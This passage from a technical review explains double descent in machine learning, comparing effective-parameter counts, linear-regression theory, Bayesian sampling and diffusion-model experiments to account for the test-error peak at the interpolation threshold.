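A single decision tree can have at most one leaf per training example, so Belkin and colleagues averaged several trees to add parameters beyond that. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. They found that test error follows a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves grows, but only falls as the number of trees grows. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

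In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the experimenter only ever adds features. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it can be written as n coefficients along n perpendicular axes in their span. Ordinary least squares finds these coefficients from the n training equations, which is the same as principal component regression with every component kept. The model therefore always fits n coefficients, however many features it has, and additional features only change the axes.

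Curth and colleagues repeated the random-feature regression on 10,000 digit images, but varied the number of components and the number of excess features separately. The error was U-shaped in the number of components and fell steadily with the number of excess features. When they stopped at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 components and then added excess features, the peak moved or disappeared. When they alternated between adding components and adding excess features, they produced several peaks, some at more than 10,000 features. A second descent could also occur in models that never fit the training data exactly.

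This is all consistent with the eigenvalue account. Keeping fewer components discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which amplify noise the most. Curth and colleagues found that the small singular values of their features grew substantially as they added raw features.

### Counting effective parameters

To put all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues count effective parameters. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x₀)y₁ + … + s_n(x₀)y_n, where the weights s_i depend on the new input x₀. For any set of inputs, the effective number of parameters is

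n × the average over those inputs of (s₁² + … + s_n²).

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. Least squares with p below n has p effective parameters on the training inputs. Beyond the threshold, every model predicts each training input's own label, so it has n effective parameters on those inputs.

On new inputs the count is different. For least squares the weights are x₀ᵀX⁺, and with isotropic features the average of their squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns of X⁺. The Gaussian calculation gives that sum, so the count on new inputs averages

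- np/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2
- n²/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

The table applies this to the example with 40 training examples, 100 equally useful features in random order and σ² = 0.04.

| p | Count on training inputs | Count on new inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 16 | 28 | 1.49 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 84 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.67 |

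By the count on new inputs, the model with 100 features is slightly simpler than the one with 16. Luan and colleagues' degrees of freedom equal the average of the two counts, which is 34 for the largest model. Plotting the test error against the count on new inputs moves the peak to the far right, where a classical statistician would expect it. Curth and colleagues obtained U-shaped curves this way for trees, boosting and linear regression on real data.

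The re-plotting reduces explanatory power. For least squares, the count on new inputs is n/σ² times the error from label noise, so the highest noise error must lie at the right-hand end of the axis, whatever causes it. The count also does not determine the total error. The models with 16 and 100 features have almost the same count, but the 16-feature model has more than twice the error because it omits most of the signal. In the plots of Curth and colleagues, too, extra features lower the whole curve as well as shifting it to the left.

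Test error can also be plotted against the length of the weights, ‖w‖. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) analyses linear and random-feature models this way. In the limiting isotropic formulas with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the excess error beyond the threshold is 4.61 when ‖w‖² is 0.61, 3.47 when it is 4, and 5 when it is 8, so the curve is U-shaped. But the error also depends on which side of the threshold the model is on. When ‖w‖² is 6, the excess error is 1 below the threshold and about 3.9 beyond it.

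Curth and colleagues also explain why earlier statisticians did not see a second descent. Classical statisticians often measured error on the training inputs themselves, with fresh noise in the labels. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old noisy label at each input, so beyond the threshold its mean squared error stays at 2σ² (σ² from the old noise and σ² from the new), however many parameters it has.

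### The cost of training at the peak

Plotting error against the effective number of parameters, even if it is a better axis, does not help someone who has already chosen p = n. People choose the number of features, sensors or examples, and only indirectly the effective number of parameters. In the table, the learner with 38 features has an error of 25.7 whichever axis is used.

People commonly take as many sensors as patterns in reduced-order models like the one Klishin and colleagues used to reconstruct sea-temperature maps. With 100 patterns and a plain pseudo-inverse, the error at 100 carefully placed sensors spiked to about 10 times the natural variability of the data. With 100 randomly placed sensors, it exceeded 100 times that variability. Predicting zero would have given an error about equal to the variability.

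Klishin and colleagues traced the spikes to the eigenvalues of the matrix that the method inverts. With well-placed sensors, the lowest eigenvalue, about 10⁻⁷, appeared only near 100 sensors. With random placement, a single badly placed sensor produced an eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁸ at the twenty-fourth sensor, and the error also spiked there, long before the threshold. With regularisation, small eigenvalues never appeared and the error fell below half the natural variability after a few sensors.

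Their formula takes the actual patterns and sensor positions as inputs, has no free parameters, and does not average over random matrices. It reproduced the position and height of the spike in all 16 configurations. This closely confirms the linear mechanism on real data, though it helps that reconstruction from sensors is itself a least-squares problem.

### A soft preference for simple solutions

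Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to neural networks. He dates it to at least the 1989 work of Opper and colleagues and reproduces it with a linear model. He explains it by what he calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that a model can represent a very wide range of functions but its training favours some over others that fit the data equally well.

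His standard example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that increases with the order of the coefficient, which makes a hard limit on the degree unnecessary. If the data lie on a straight line, the model uses the low-order terms and fits a straight line. If the data are pure noise, the same model can still fit them exactly.

In Wilson's account, the training loss selects the solution until the model can fit everything. After that, many solutions fit equally well. As parameters increase, flat solutions, whose loss changes little when the weights change, occupy a growing share of the available volume, so training is more likely to find one. To measure flatness he uses the effective dimensionality

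λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives and α is a fixed constant. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had already used this quantity to explain double descent. Wilson plots it for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100. It rises with the width of the layers up to the region of exact fit and then falls together with the test loss.

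Curth and colleagues object that the measure cannot explain the peak in linear regression, because it does not decrease once p exceeds n. The nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX are those of XXᵀ, and adding a feature with column c adds ccᵀ to XXᵀ, which cannot lower any eigenvalue. With α fixed, no term of the sum can fall. Dividing the matrix by p does not solve the problem for isotropic features, because the n eigenvalues then gather around 1 and the sum approaches its maximum. Wilson's plot for a linear model does show a fall, so that fall must depend on some further choice of scaling or α. For linear regression, the count on new inputs is the better description.

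Wilson's argument has a formal side that does not depend on this measure. If one can store a trained model in C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If two networks both fit 50,000 examples exactly, and one compresses to 1,000 bytes and the other to 500, the bounds on their error rates at 95% confidence are about 24% and 17%. The number of parameters does not enter the calculation. Wilson cites work in which larger models in the second descent were more compressible, so bounds of this type followed the double descent curve. Such a bound applies to networks of any kind but, unlike the linear formulas, does not give the exact height of the peak.

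The two views are compatible with the linear results. Choosing the minimum-norm solution is a soft preference for short weight vectors, and calculations in the linear model show when this preference helps. With isotropic features, it shrinks the estimated signal toward zero as the number of features grows, but it does almost no harm when the features are many measurements of a few hidden variables.

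### Peaks in networks, with and without sampling

Recent experiments on small networks find the peak, though not always. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the test accuracy of fully connected networks trained on 10,000 digit images rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% with 93 times as many parameters as examples. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had its highest test error near the threshold, at 8 channels, and then improved steadily to 72.0% accuracy at 4.15 million parameters.

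In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) asked whether the peak comes from the network or from how its weights are chosen. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, after replacing 20% or all of the labels with random ones. One set of networks was trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, from eight random starts per width. The other was trained with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to every step so that the weights keep moving and approximately sample the posterior distribution under a Gaussian prior. For this second set, they ran eight chains per width, discarded the first 100,000 of 200,000 steps, kept ten samples from each chain and averaged the predicted probabilities.

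The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. With completely random labels, the best possible prediction is a probability of 1/10 for every class, which gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. At width 14, near the threshold, gradient descent had a loss of 8.659 because its predictions were confident and wrong, while the sampled average had a loss of 2.303. With 20% random labels, gradient descent again produced a peak, but the sampled average had no pronounced peak.

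Cheng and Spiegel also bound the excess loss of the trained network by a sum of four terms. The first compares the true labels with the best the network can represent, and is zero when all labels are random. The second is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the weights in advance. It can only grow with the model class, so it cannot cause a descent. The third depends on the choice of prior. The fourth is the extra loss from using a single best-fitting network instead of the Bayesian average, and the experiment suggests that it is a major contributor to the peak. Because the sum is an upper bound and they did not estimate every term, this does not prove that the fourth dominates.

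Linear regression behaves the same way. With the correct Gaussian prior, the posterior average is the fit with the best weight decay, and its excess error is σ²G. Posterior samples scatter around this average with total variance σ²G, so a single sample has excess error 2σ²G and an average of K samples has (1 + 1/K)σ²G. For n = p, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the excess error is 0.36 for one sample and 0.20 for an average of eight, while the minimum-norm fit has infinite mean error.

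The agreement is suggestive, but the experiment does not isolate the linear mechanism. Cheng and Spiegel did not track small eigenvalues, and their two methods differ in more than sampling. The Gaussian prior pulls the weights towards its mean, whereas their gradient descent had no weight decay. For the second layer at width 14, this pull equals a weight decay of about 0.0013 in the gradient step, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary regularisation. Averaging alone also helped. With 20% random labels, the error curve of gradient-descent networks fell steadily once 32 of them were averaged. With all labels random, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it.

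Cheng and Spiegel checked the sampler with chains twice as long and with smaller steps, and the loss of the sampled average changed by at most 0.019. They caution that this does not establish convergence and that they did not test the largest modern architectures.

Bayesian methods do not always remove the peak. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) aims to show that Bayesian estimators can also have a second descent, and uses polynomial regression as its detailed example. In the isotropic linear model, whether the peak remains depends on the prior. In the case above, with n = p, a prior with an expected ‖β‖² of 100 instead of 1 gives a weight decay 100 times too small, which raises the excess error from 0.18 to 0.99.

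### A peak without a useful second descent

The largest networks in these tests are image generators. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, which is a regression problem. Urfin and colleagues gave each of n images m fixed noise patterns, so the model had to satisfy nmd equations, one for each of the d pixels in every noisy copy.

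If the threshold is where the number of parameters equals the number of equations, then 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels with 8 noise patterns each should give a peak near 17 million parameters. The peaks were approximately where expected from this count, and they moved to larger models as the numbers of images and noise patterns increased. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the count to hold in general, because noisy copies of the same image are strongly correlated and convolutional networks use each weight many times.

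Beyond the peak, the variance fell, as in linear regression, but the bias rose and the test loss settled above its earlier minimum. Fitting many noisy copies of the same images exactly pushes the model towards a function that reproduces the training images, and larger models get closer to it. Urfin and colleagues derived the same behaviour for a random-features model. There, the second descent went below the first minimum with one noise pattern per image, but with two the exact fit was already harmful.

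Ordinary training draws new noise on every pass through the data, which makes m about 2,000 for a standard model on CIFAR-10. By the same count, the peak would be near 300 billion parameters. Practical models have far fewer parameters and are in the range where the test loss is already rising.

Regularisation made the test loss fall steadily with model size, as the linear theory predicts. In the random-features model, this happened when each model had its best weight decay. In the face networks, it happened when training stopped at the lowest test loss, and the largest early-stopped networks beat every fully trained small one. A separate measure of image quality still had a second descent under this stopping rule. The tests cover a single data set, and Urfin and colleagues describe their networks as substantially smaller than the state of the art.

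### Why large models rarely show the peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how the loss of language models and vision transformers changes with size. They suggest that regularisation may be the reason, whether explicit or from early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. They conclude that the peak has little direct practical importance but remains useful for testing broader theories.

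*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) finds that double descent is not really relevant for properly regularised models that use their resources efficiently. In the solvable model of *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026), a sharp peak appears where performance stops being limited by data and starts being limited by model size, which the paper attributes to fitting without weight decay rather than to the scaling law.

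Language models may also be on the underparameterised side of the threshold, as Wilson notes many are. At ten examples per parameter, the linear noise term is only 0.11σ², far below its peak. The linear theory predicts a smooth scaling curve both for such a model and for one with well-chosen weight decay, so these studies do not test the linear mechanism. Testing it would require training large models without regularisation until they fit their data exactly, at sizes on both sides of the threshold.
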